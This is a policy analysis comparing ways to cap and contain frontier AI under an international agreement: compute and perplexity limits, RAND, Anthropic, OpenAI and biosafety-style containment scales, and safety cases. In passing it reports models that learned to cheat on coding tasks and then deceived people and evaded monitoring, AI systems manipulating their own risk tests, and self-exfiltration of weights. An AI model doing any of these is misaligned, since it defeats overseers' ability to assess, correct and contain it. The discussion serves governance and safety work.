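A developer could try to stay under a limit of 10^24 FLOP by splitting one training run into several, or by building on a model that someone else had trained. An agreement therefore has to specify which operations count toward a model's total.

In MIRI's draft, a training run is any process that optimises a model's parameters. That includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a program rewards the model for good answers) and large searches for the best training settings, if these update parameters. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement falls under the lower limit of 10^23.

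The *Appendixes* to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* give a much wider definition. They define a "compute causal graph", which contains every computation whose result, if different, could have changed the model's output. For a fine-tuned model, the developer adds the compute for fine-tuning to the compute for the original model. For a distilled model, in which a small "student" learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", the total includes the compute for training both.

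If a company downloads gpt-oss-120B and trains it for another 10^23 FLOP, Aguirre's method gives the resulting model a total of 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of it from OpenAI's original training. MIRI's rules count only the new 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's method is easier to check because inspectors only need to know about training done since the agreement began. Aguirre's method better reflects the total computation behind a model, but it requires the training history of every ancestor, including models from foreign companies that may never have published their figures.

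Taken literally, Aguirre's definition also has some strange results. If a teacher is exactly at the 10^27 limit, any student distilled from it is over the limit, however small. The tally also goes back through AI-written inputs until it reaches one that a human significantly changed, so a developer who collected text from the web would have to count the training compute of whatever models wrote the unedited parts. Nobody could calculate that, so an agency would have to rely on approximations, which Aguirre allows for.

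Aguirre's scheme also leaves out failed experiments, because trial models that people examine and discard do not count towards the total for the model they keep. Most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final runs, so the scheme could miss most of a project's computation. A developer could train a hundred variants, keep the best and report a hundredth of the compute used. MIRI covers some of this by counting large searches.

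### Why a fixed number ages

The best-known reason thresholds age is algorithmic progress. If compute needs keep falling threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years. A developer could then reach it below MIRI's monitored threshold, without permission. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite a finding that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

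The threefold estimate dates from 2024, and the current rate may be higher. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said in a personal capacity that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI development seems to come from using compute more efficiently rather than from using more of it (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

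Reinforcement learning after pre-training has become another major source of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training. On an index of overall capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, and much of that 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning. For comparison, the best score among downloadable reasoning models has been rising by about 13 points a year on a similar index.

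Reinforcement learning counts towards a training total, so a compute limit at least partly covers it. But if regulators base the limit on the size of pre-training runs, it can be far too high once developers find a way to add the same capability with less compute. MIRI's lower limit for post-training is a sensible precaution against this.

Distillation lets a developer transfer some of a large model's capabilities to another model, called the student, using a small fraction of the compute that trained the large model. A threshold that counted only the student's own training would leave out most of the compute that went into producing it.

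MIRI's training limits don't cover capability that developers gain by spending more compute on inference, because that compute doesn't count towards a model's training total. The draft's definition of methods for creating frontier models also leaves out techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. Under these rules, people could keep finding better ways to run existing models. Scher and colleagues concede that the shift towards inference may be an early sign that their approach is becoming less reliable.

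Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to the computation behind a connected series of outputs, so millions of unrelated conversations would presumably not be counted together. The limit would cover the combined computation of a large team of AI agents working from each other's results, because their outputs depend on one another. That seems the right distinction for safety, but an inspector outside the data centre would find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

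Lowering the threshold each year would in principle deal with algorithmic progress. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that with a lower threshold, more people are able to break the agreement and enforcement costs more, and at some point inspectors can no longer find the undeclared sites that matter. New hardware makes these sites even harder to find because the same amount of compute fits into a smaller building. MIRI's research ban is meant to slow both kinds of progress. Without such a ban, an agreement based on a fixed threshold would probably be useful for a few years and then mostly affect people it wasn't meant to restrict.

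### Should the law contain a number at all?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, thinks governments rely too much on compute thresholds. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small new models often outperform larger old ones, and she thinks anyone who sets a fixed threshold overestimates how well people can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She would prefer thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

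Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a threshold lets a regulator ignore the great majority of models and examine the few that might be dangerous. They argue that tests of those models should then determine the developer's obligations, and that the regulator should revise the threshold as the technology changes.

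This is a good defense of the EU's threshold, which leads to further assessment, but not of a ban. Under MIRI's draft, a developer above 10^24 FLOP normally has no later chance to show that its model is harmless, and a dangerous model below 10^22 FLOP doesn't trigger an initial screening. Scher and colleagues accept, for the sake of caution, that some harmless models will be banned, and they rely on the research restrictions to prevent dangerous models below the lower threshold.

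Revision is also harder between rivals than within the EU. Under MIRI's consensus rule, either the United States or China could keep an outdated limit in place by doing nothing. Aguirre would let an international agency, after consulting member states, lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms or raise it if that was safe. States might do better to agree on a schedule at the start, such as cutting the limit by a factor of three each year unless both sides decide otherwise. The limit would then at least keep falling during a deadlock.

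### Limiting capability instead

Companies' safety policies already tie some safeguards to tests of what a model can do. In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a more general measure that several developers could share, based on how well a model predicts text after pre-training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's results even though they would show competitors where it stood.

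The measure is the average surprise at each token in a body of text that the model has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers also call this score pre-training loss. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.76 means that the model's uncertainty about each token is, on average, about that of a choice between two equally likely options.

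overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specified milestone. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to the summary in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. OpenAI's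 essay, which is a proposal for AI companies and far from a treaty, doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP as the basis for a limit. If someone finds a way to pre-train an equally good model with a third of the compute, that model will have the same perplexity and still hit the limit. Developers also measure loss throughout training, so they could stop a run when it reached the agreed value.

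They could not tell in advance what the model would be able to do at that value. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

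极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary on the exchange, reports more of the data that Kaplan released:

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed never to train a model that scored below 0.89, they would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of the company's progress between those models. It would have blocked the models that followed, because pre-training has improved a lot since GPT-5.3.

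Kaplan also worries that such a limit would give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A model trained to earn rewards may learn to exploit mistakes in the grading. 极客慢生活 cites Anthropic research from 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. While the limit was in place, developers could also look for better training methods to use once it was relaxed.

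Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a perplexity limit would slow AI progress, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a line that predicts each model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its release date and the perplexity of its underlying pre-trained model. At equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best models of this type overall. Progress outside pre-training thus accounted for about 52 per cent of the total, with a confidence interval from 35 to 75 per cent.

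If the leading companies are similar, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov isn't sure they are, particularly once a limit leaves post-training and inference as the only ways to improve. Companies would then presumably move staff and compute into those areas, which would make the slowdown smaller.

### Could developers cheat?

Developers are tempted to make their models look better than they are on ordinary benchmarks, but a perplexity limit would give them a reason to make their models look worse, which is easier. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text.

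An auditor would spot that trick immediately. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project worry more about changes that might have an innocent explanation, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens or a training goal other than predicting the next token. They propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

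Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare between companies, because they depend on how each company divides up text and what it trains on. Larsen and colleagues don't see this as a big obstacle, since a third party could assemble a shared test set. Ivanov's results support this view to some extent. Ivanov got much the same result from perplexity on web text, on code and on a mixture of other data, after adjusting for differences in how the models divide text.

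Larsen and colleagues share Kaplan's concern about unused research piling up. A thief could steal it, or a company that left the arrangement could use it to catch up very quickly. They also think today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They still favour the proposal because even a temporary delay gives more time and a flawed standard can be improved. However, they would like developers to limit progress in pre-training algorithms as well.

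Perplexity is also harder to use in a treaty, because inspectors would need access to the model before post-training, and probably to the code that produced it. These are among a company's most valuable secrets, and the United States and China would be asking each other's companies to reveal them. Inspectors can estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they ran, without access to the model. Perplexity would therefore make more sense as an additional test at sites that inspectors already monitor than as a replacement for the limit on compute.

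## Existing scales for grading containment

Limits on compute and perplexity do not specify how securely a state must hold the models it is allowed to build. A government could tell others that it held a model "at level 3", but this would reassure them only if everyone agreed on what level 3 required. Microbiologists, security researchers and AI companies have scales that states could borrow from.

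### The parts of a level

A containment level needs a trigger, a threat, measures and a consequence. In a hypothetical treaty, level 3 might apply to any model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon (the trigger). The operator would have to protect the weights from a criminal group that had bribed an employee (the threat). It would have to keep the weights on machines with no direct internet connection and require two people to approve any access (the measures). If inspectors found either measure missing, the operator would have to shut the model down until it fixed the problem (the consequence).

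If a scale has no trigger, each state decides for itself which of its models need strong protection. If it doesn't specify a threat, inspectors can check that the operator installed the required security measures, but not whether those measures are good enough. If a level has no consequence, it is only advisory. Each level also needs a standard of evidence, which separate scales for testing and assurance try to supply.

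### Biosafety levels

The oldest of these scales tells laboratories how to handle dangerous microbes. The best-known version comes from a manual by two US agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health:

- Level 1 covers microbes that don't make healthy adults ill. Staff can work at an open bench and wash their hands afterwards.
- Level 2 covers moderate hazards such as salmonella. The laboratory restricts access, and staff use a ventilated cabinet for work that could splash or create a mist.
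- Level 3 covers microbes that can spread through the air and kill, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Air flows into the laboratory from the corridor and not the other way, and staff enter through two sets of doors.
- Level 4 covers life-threatening microbes with no known treatment, such as the Marburg virus. Staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply, or handle everything through the gloves of a sealed cabinet.

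The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the microbe. A hospital laboratory can do simple tests on a tuberculosis patient's sample at level 2, but it needs level 3 to grow the bacteria. An AI scale would similarly need to account for how a model is used, because a model that only answers questions for vetted users is easier to contain than one that writes and runs code inside its developer's network.

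When the risk is unclear, the manual recommends stricter safeguards than may prove necessary. It is advisory, though many agencies and organisations base their own rules on it.

### RAND's security levels

RAND, an American research institute, graded attackers instead of hazards. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* set out five security levels for developers:

| Level | Attacker that the developer should be able to keep out |
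|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those agencies when the theft is a top priority |

This part of the scale would suit a treaty well, because it states the threat plainly and applies to any site, regardless of which model it holds. But it does not specify what would trigger a level or what consequence would follow. The report listed measures for each level, with the warning that they were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

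Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each of several dangerous capabilities. The levels follow RAND's goals but not its lists of measures. The framework recommends level "2+" for a model that gives substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, level 3 for one that has substantially sped up AI progress, and level 4 for one that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost.

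Level 2+ is Google's own addition, which builds on RAND's SL2 by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google's examples include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and staff who can respond to a break-in at any hour. Level 3 may add controls that stop anyone from reaching the weights alone, and level 4 may add further isolation of the weights and stronger data-centre security.

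Google doesn't bind itself to these levels and can accept weaker security if it judges this adequate, for instance because rivals protect similar models no better. If every company reasoned this way, none would have to improve until another did. Google says its recommendations will work only if the whole field follows them.

RAND's scale also covers only half of containment, because RAND designed it to defend against outside thieves and human insiders, not against a model that tries to copy itself out of its developer's network. Google acknowledges that the levels were not made for risks from misaligned models and AI-driven research, but uses them because it knows of no better reference.

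Progress towards the upper levels since 2024 is hard to see from outside. Google and Anthropic both recommend SL4 for models that can automate AI research, but neither promises to reach it alone. Anthropic's closest commitment is to pursue research projects on protecting against the world's best-resourced attackers, which is roughly the aim of SL5. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that these projects had started.

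### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), introduced in 2023, on the idea of biosafety levels. An ASL originally described both a class of models and the safeguards they needed, but from October 2024 it meant only the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

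The company has since given up that commitment in its old form. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, uses ASLs only to describe safeguards already in place. Anthropic found that listing specific controls for future models was too rigid. The policy now names four capabilities and says what a developer should be able to argue about each:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
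- replacing the few specialists who could design new ones
- working with so much access and trust that sabotage by the model could make a later catastrophe substantially more likely
- automating or dramatically speeding up research in important fields, above all AI itself.

For each one, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the two can differ widely. If a model could stand in for specialists in new weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers protect it at roughly SL4, but commits itself only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. Its 2024 plans for ASL-3 included requiring several people to approve any access to the weights and using fake weights to catch intruders.

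The trigger for automated AI research shows how hard these thresholds are to write. One way to meet it is for AI to double the rate of progress. Anthropic gives the example of developers who normally gain a factor of 3 from more compute and 3 from better algorithms each year, or 9 in total. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, or a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Someone would also have to judge whether AI plausibly caused most of the increase. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and says that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". A foreign inspector with less information would find the definition even harder to apply.

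Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two situations. In the first, it has a model that can automate AI research, or will have one very soon, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's own are weaker. At other times it may pause, or it may continue and explain its reasons in a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. The company argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace. A compute agreement is supposed to solve this problem, since the states that signed it could make all their developers stop together.

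The policy also lets the required security depend on who has accepted the rules. Developers would protect their models from the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, but those inside it would not have to guard against theft by each other. This would save a great deal of money, but it looks unwise for an agreement between the United States and China, because a government preparing to leave the agreement would have a strong reason to steal its partner's models before leaving.

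### OpenAI's tiers and a Chinese framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is High if it would significantly increase an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have security controls for a High model during development and safeguards before release. A model is Critical if it would create a new kind of threat, and it needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never releases it. OpenAI must stop developing a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards.

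This is the clearest consequence in any of the company policies discussed here. In May 2026, OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover its duties under European and Californian law. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it depends on legal compute thresholds, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. A model can therefore count as dangerous under one of OpenAI's documents and not the other.

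METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies, none of them Chinese. The nearest Chinese equivalent is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sorts risks into green, yellow and red zones. A yellow line is an early warning, after which the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control deployment. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it means suspending development, deployment or both. Assessors place a model by considering what it can do, who might misuse it and where it will run.

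The red zone resembles OpenAI's Critical tier, so American and Chinese negotiators would start from compatible ideas about when a developer should stop. They would still have to agree on the tests for deciding whether a model has reached that level.

### Counting dangerous traits

The appendix to Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes risk tiers that governments would enforce. A system's tier, from 0 to 3, is the number of these traits it has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Any model above the proposed compute limits for training or inference goes into tier 4, which is forbidden until states agree to raise the limits.

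The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) uses the same triggers. It places AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in tier 1 because AlphaFold is better than any human at one narrow task and is neither autonomous nor general. It places OpenAI's o3 in tier 2 because o3 combines generality with expert-level reasoning.

Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, and the two tables look almost the same, but their requirements differ. Before anyone deployed a tier 3 system, Aguirre's version would require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that bounded the risk of major harm. The institute's version would require formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications. The proof would have to cover robustness to malicious use and show that the system would never resist being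 turned off. The institute describes today's neural networks as "unverifiable black-box" systems, so its tier 3 would in practice ban any highly autonomous and general AI of the kind companies now build, while Aguirre's might allow some of it.

Counting traits is simple, but it treats all three as equally dangerous in every combination. It also puts a general-purpose tutor and a general-purpose weapons designer in the same tier if both are intelligent and neither can act alone. The authorities would have to distinguish between them later, when they assessed the risk of deployment.

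### Grading by expected harm

An Oxford workshop looked for a better way to define tiers. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend basing tiers on the harm a system is likely to cause, as regulators do for nuclear power and aviation. In one of their examples, a 1 per cent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 per cent chance unacceptable.

Tests of what a model can do are easier, but they give only a lower bound on its abilities, because the testers may not have found the best way to use it. They also provide little evidence about who would misuse the model or how much damage would follow if a safeguard failed.

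For a single route to harm, the calculation might look like this:

expected deaths per year = chance of theft × chance of an attack after theft × deaths per attack

If the yearly chance of theft is 10 per cent, the chance that a theft leads to an attack is 2 per cent and an attack would kill 50,000 people, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones for a real model. If better security cut the yearly chance of theft to 1 per cent, the expected toll would fall to 10 deaths a year and the model might move down a tier.

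That makes sense for deciding whether to release a model, but it would be circular as the trigger for a containment level. An operator could secure a model well, get a lower level, and then argue that the lower level required less security. The trigger has to be the harm expected without any safeguards. Google's framework already makes this distinction by assessing a model's inherent risk first and then the risk that remains after safeguards.

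Caputo and colleagues would deal with uncertainty by adding a safety buffer, larger where measurements are worse and at higher tiers. If a tier began at 100 expected deaths and estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, a regulator could move any model with an estimate above about 33 into that tier. The approach works best for cybersecurity, where years of incident reports give a baseline. Possible outcomes from loss of control vary so much that the approach works badly there, so they would use agreed scenarios instead, and capability tests if that failed too.

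They also describe two ways to choose the safeguards for a tier. A company could pick the cheapest set that reduces the risk enough, or a regulator could prescribe particular safeguards regardless of cost. They think the second, stricter approach may be warranted for protecting the weights against theft. It almost certainly is in a treaty between rivals, because an inspector can check that a developer has installed a particular control but can't easily check the developer's estimate of how much the control helps.

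### What each scale grades

| Scale | What it grades | Levels | If the measures are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels | Hazard of the microbe and the work | 1 to 4 | Depends on national and institutional rules |
| RAND | Attacker | SL1 to SL5 | Not specified |
| Google | Capability, matched to an attacker | Security levels 2+, 3 and 4 | Google judges whether its security is adequate anyway |
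| Anthropic | Capability | Four thresholds | Public risk report, and delay in two situations |
| OpenAI | Capability | High and Critical | No release at High, no further development at Critical |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Capability, attacker and setting | Green, yellow and red | Suspension in the red zone |
| Keep the Future Human | Number of dangerous traits, then compute | 0 to 4 | No approval |
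| Future of Life Institute | Number of dangerous traits, then compute | 0 to 4 | No approval |
| Caputo and colleagues | Expected harm | Number left open | No deployment if the risk stays unacceptable |

The scales grade different things, so their numbers can't be compared. A level 3 biosafety laboratory is one level below the top, while SL3 is in the middle of RAND's scale and two levels below what a developer would need to defend against a determined state. Tier 3 on the Future of Life Institute's scale requires a mathematical proof that nobody knows how to produce for a large neural network.

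Comparing level numbers can be misleading even when two scales look closely related. RAND's SL3 is meant to protect against insiders, but in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated and state-compromised insiders from its ASL-3 security standard. It reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely to misuse a model by bypassing its safeguards than by stealing it, and that few employees could carry out a theft. Google's level 2+ is meant to address insider threats, despite its lower number. An official who knew only that an American company was at level 3 and a Chinese one at level 2 could wrongly conclude that the American company's models were harder to steal.

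### One model on three scales

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that is excellent at hacking but loses track of long tasks. It can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them. A person has to choose the target, run each step and decide what to do next.

The model would probably rate High under OpenAI's framework, because it removes a bottleneck that now limits cyberattacks. It wouldn't rate Critical, which requires a model to break into many well-protected systems without human intervention or carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. Someone could even argue that it falls below High, because a model that needs this much help hasn't automated anything.

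The model's weak autonomy makes little difference on Google's scale, because a skilled team could supply the planning it lacks. The model gets security level 2+ if it gives attackers enough help to cause severe additional harm. Google accepts that a well-resourced state might want to steal such a model, but expects automated defences and society's adaptation to limit the damage, and doesn't think stronger security would justify the harm to innovation.

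The Future of Life Institute would put the model in tier 2, for generality and intelligence. The developer would have to register the training run, and national authorities would have to approve a risk estimate before deployment. Explicit cybersecurity requirements start at tier 3, so tier 2 has no explicit rule about protecting the weights. If the developer had trained the model only for hacking, it would not count as general and would drop to tier 1, which has lighter rules and doesn't require developers to register training.

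Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so its scale would not require the company to restrict the model, though it might well do so for other reasons.

If the model gains enough autonomy to run a whole attack by itself, it becomes Critical on OpenAI's scale and moves to tier 3 on the Future of Life Institute's. OpenAI's scale then requires development to stop until suitable safeguards exist. Google's recommendation for cyber ability stays at 2+, because its scale has only one cyber threshold. A treaty that let each country choose its own scale would therefore allow very different protection for the same model.

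### Where the biosafety comparison fails

Biosafety levels work partly because microbes change slowly, so laboratories can rely on an expert description of a known microbe for years. But a developer can make an AI model more capable in an afternoon by giving it new tools or more time to reason, and a newly discovered way around its safeguards can make it more dangerous even if the model hasn't changed. Caputo and colleagues therefore want developers to classify a system before training, at checkpoints during it, after post-training and again after release if the model or the threat changes.

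Contact tracing and isolation sometimes contain an escaped disease, but there is no equivalent for stolen model weights, which thieves can send over a network and store in several countries. An AI scale therefore needs to put even more emphasis than a biosafety scale on preventing the first escape.

Microbes also don't behave differently when tested. Anthropic warns that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, and that AI may soon do much of the research used to assess its own risks. An assessor could then put a model in too low a tier because the model had influenced the evidence.

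Laboratory staff have a personal reason to follow biosafety rules, since they would probably be the first to fall ill if an agent escaped. AI company employees face no special risk if someone steals a model. Biosafety also has no international inspectorate that could be copied for AI. The main exception is that the World Health Organization inspects the two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, that are allowed to keep the smallpox virus. For other laboratories, countries generally rely on each other's authorities to confirm that a laboratory meets its biosafety level.

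A biosafety level can describe a room as well as a microbe, so an official can approve a laboratory before anyone decides what to study there. This feature would still transfer well to AI, because states could approve data centres in the same way. Inspectors from both sides would check that a building met a given level, and the operator could then hold only models that required that level or a lower one. The inspectors would not have to examine the building again for each new model, only check that it still met the standard.

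### What happened when a model reached the top tier

Caputo and colleagues defend tiers by arguing that they force people to decide in advance how much risk is too much and what to do when a system exceeds it. Deciding early is valuable because a company with a nearly finished product has strong reasons to decide that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework tested this argument in practice in August 2026.

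On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model then in development, might be Critical for cybersecurity. It had already tightened its research systems after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run. It moved Astra's workloads into more isolated environments and left many of them paused until they met the new standard. Automated monitors now check all of Astra's tool use. If they flag a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can rule out a breach within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers.

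The threshold seems to have helped bring about these expensive steps, though the Hugging Face incident clearly did too. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. OpenAI released the model two days later (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026).

The 2025 framework set a trigger for halting development until OpenAI had specified safeguards, but it didn't say what those safeguards should be. OpenAI then wrote the requirements in a few weeks, while some of Astra's training continued under them, and decided for itself that they were sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, had complained that the framework's sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, and so didn't amount to much of a commitment. The Astra case supports that complaint, because even if OpenAI judged the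 safeguards correctly, outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with.

Anthropic's experience is a reason not to make a scale too rigid. It tried to list the controls for future models in advance and decided that the lists were too inflexible. Biosafety has moved in a similar direction, and the World Health Organization's 2020 laboratory manual puts more emphasis on assessing each case than on fixed levels. But case-by-case arguments are harder to use between rivals. Anthropic warns that parties may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and recommends that third parties judge the arguments and that countries harmonise their standards of evidence.

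For a treaty, the sensible compromise would be to fix the triggers, threats and consequences in the main text and put the measures in an annex that technical experts from both sides update regularly. If they couldn't agree on an update, the old measures should stay in force as a minimum. An operator whose model reached a level with no agreed measures would have to stop until both sides approved some. OpenAI's rule has the same requirement, except that OpenAI could approve the measures itself.

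## What evidence would show that a containment level is met

Each containment level has to set a standard for the evidence as well as for the safeguards. Engineers in other fields have graded both for decades, and some governments already accept each other's security certificates.

### How other fields grade evidence

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products such as firewalls and smart cards. The vendor writes down what the product protects and against what kind of attacker. A licensed laboratory then checks that claim at one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), each of which adds to the one before:

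| Level | What the laboratory examines |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | The product's behaviour and its manuals |
| EAL2 | Also an outline of the design and the vendor's own tests |
| EAL3 | Also the security of the vendor's development site |
| EAL4 | Also the detailed design and source code |
| EAL5 | Also a more structured, partly formal design |
| EAL6 | Also a mathematical model of the security rules, and resistance to highly skilled attackers |
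| EAL7 | Also a mathematical description of the design, with proofs |

A higher Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) mainly means that evaluators examined a product's security claims more rigorously, and those claims may still be very limited. Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in 2002, but the security claim it covered assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual attempts to break in. The laboratory had fairly good evidence for that modest claim, but a buyer who took EAL4 for a grade of protection would have thought the product much safer than it was.

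Engineers use safety integrity levels (SILs), defined in the international standard IEC 61508, to set reliability requirements for safeguards such as the emergency shutdown valve in a chemical plant. The four levels limit how often a safety function may fail when it is needed, from less than one time in 10 at SIL 1 to less than one in 10,000 at SIL 4. Nobody can directly measure how rarely complicated software fails, so the standard also requires stricter development methods at higher levels. At SIL 4, the assessor must come from an independent organisation.

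A containment level would need elements of both safety integrity levels (SILs) and evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Like a SIL, it could state how often a barrier around the model may fail. Like an EAL, it could state whether inspectors must see the barrier's design and source code or only test it from outside.

### Accepting another country's certificate

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement is the closest precedent for a treaty in which one state relies on another's assurance about containment. It has more than 30 member countries, including the United States, Germany, Japan and India. When one member certifies a product, the others accept the certificate without repeating the evaluation. Members that issue certificates also periodically examine each other's certification bodies.

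Members place only limited trust in each other's certificates. They used to accept certificates up to EAL4. Under the text they adopted in 2014, they accept most certificates only up to EAL2, where the laboratory doesn't look at source code. They still accept certificates up to EAL4 when a product meets a shared specification that experts from several countries wrote for that type of product. A member can refuse any certificate for a system that handles classified information.

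A smaller group of European states went further and accepted certificates up to EAL7 for smart cards and a few similar devices. Their experts had worked out in detail how to attack such devices and how to rate the attacks. For AI, this suggests starting with one narrow kind of site, such as a data centre that stores weights and serves no customers, and agreeing on exactly how to test it.

China isn't a member of the arrangement and certifies products under its own scheme. If allies accept so little of each other's work on firewalls, the United States and China are unlikely to accept each other's certificates for the most dangerous AI models. They would want to see at least some of the evidence themselves.

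### Building a safety case

That evidence would probably be a safety case, the structured argument that some of the proposed risk tiers already require. In the earlier example, a building's only outside link carries one megabit per second, so copying out two terabytes of weights takes about six months.

1. **Claim.** The operator states something specific enough to be false: nobody, including the model, can copy the weights out before staff notice and stop it.
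2. **Argument.** The operator breaks this into smaller claims that together imply it. The cable is the only way out, it can't carry data any faster, nobody can leave with a storage device, and staff review the traffic every week.
3. **Evidence.** Each smaller claim gets its own support, such as a wiring survey, a measurement of the link, or a drill in which testers try to smuggle out dummy data.
4. **Challenge.** Someone who wants the case to fail looks for ways in which it could be wrong. A challenger might point out that a thief could compress the weights to a quarter of their size and still have a useful model, which cuts six months to under seven weeks. Weekly reviews would still be enough, but reviews every two months would not.

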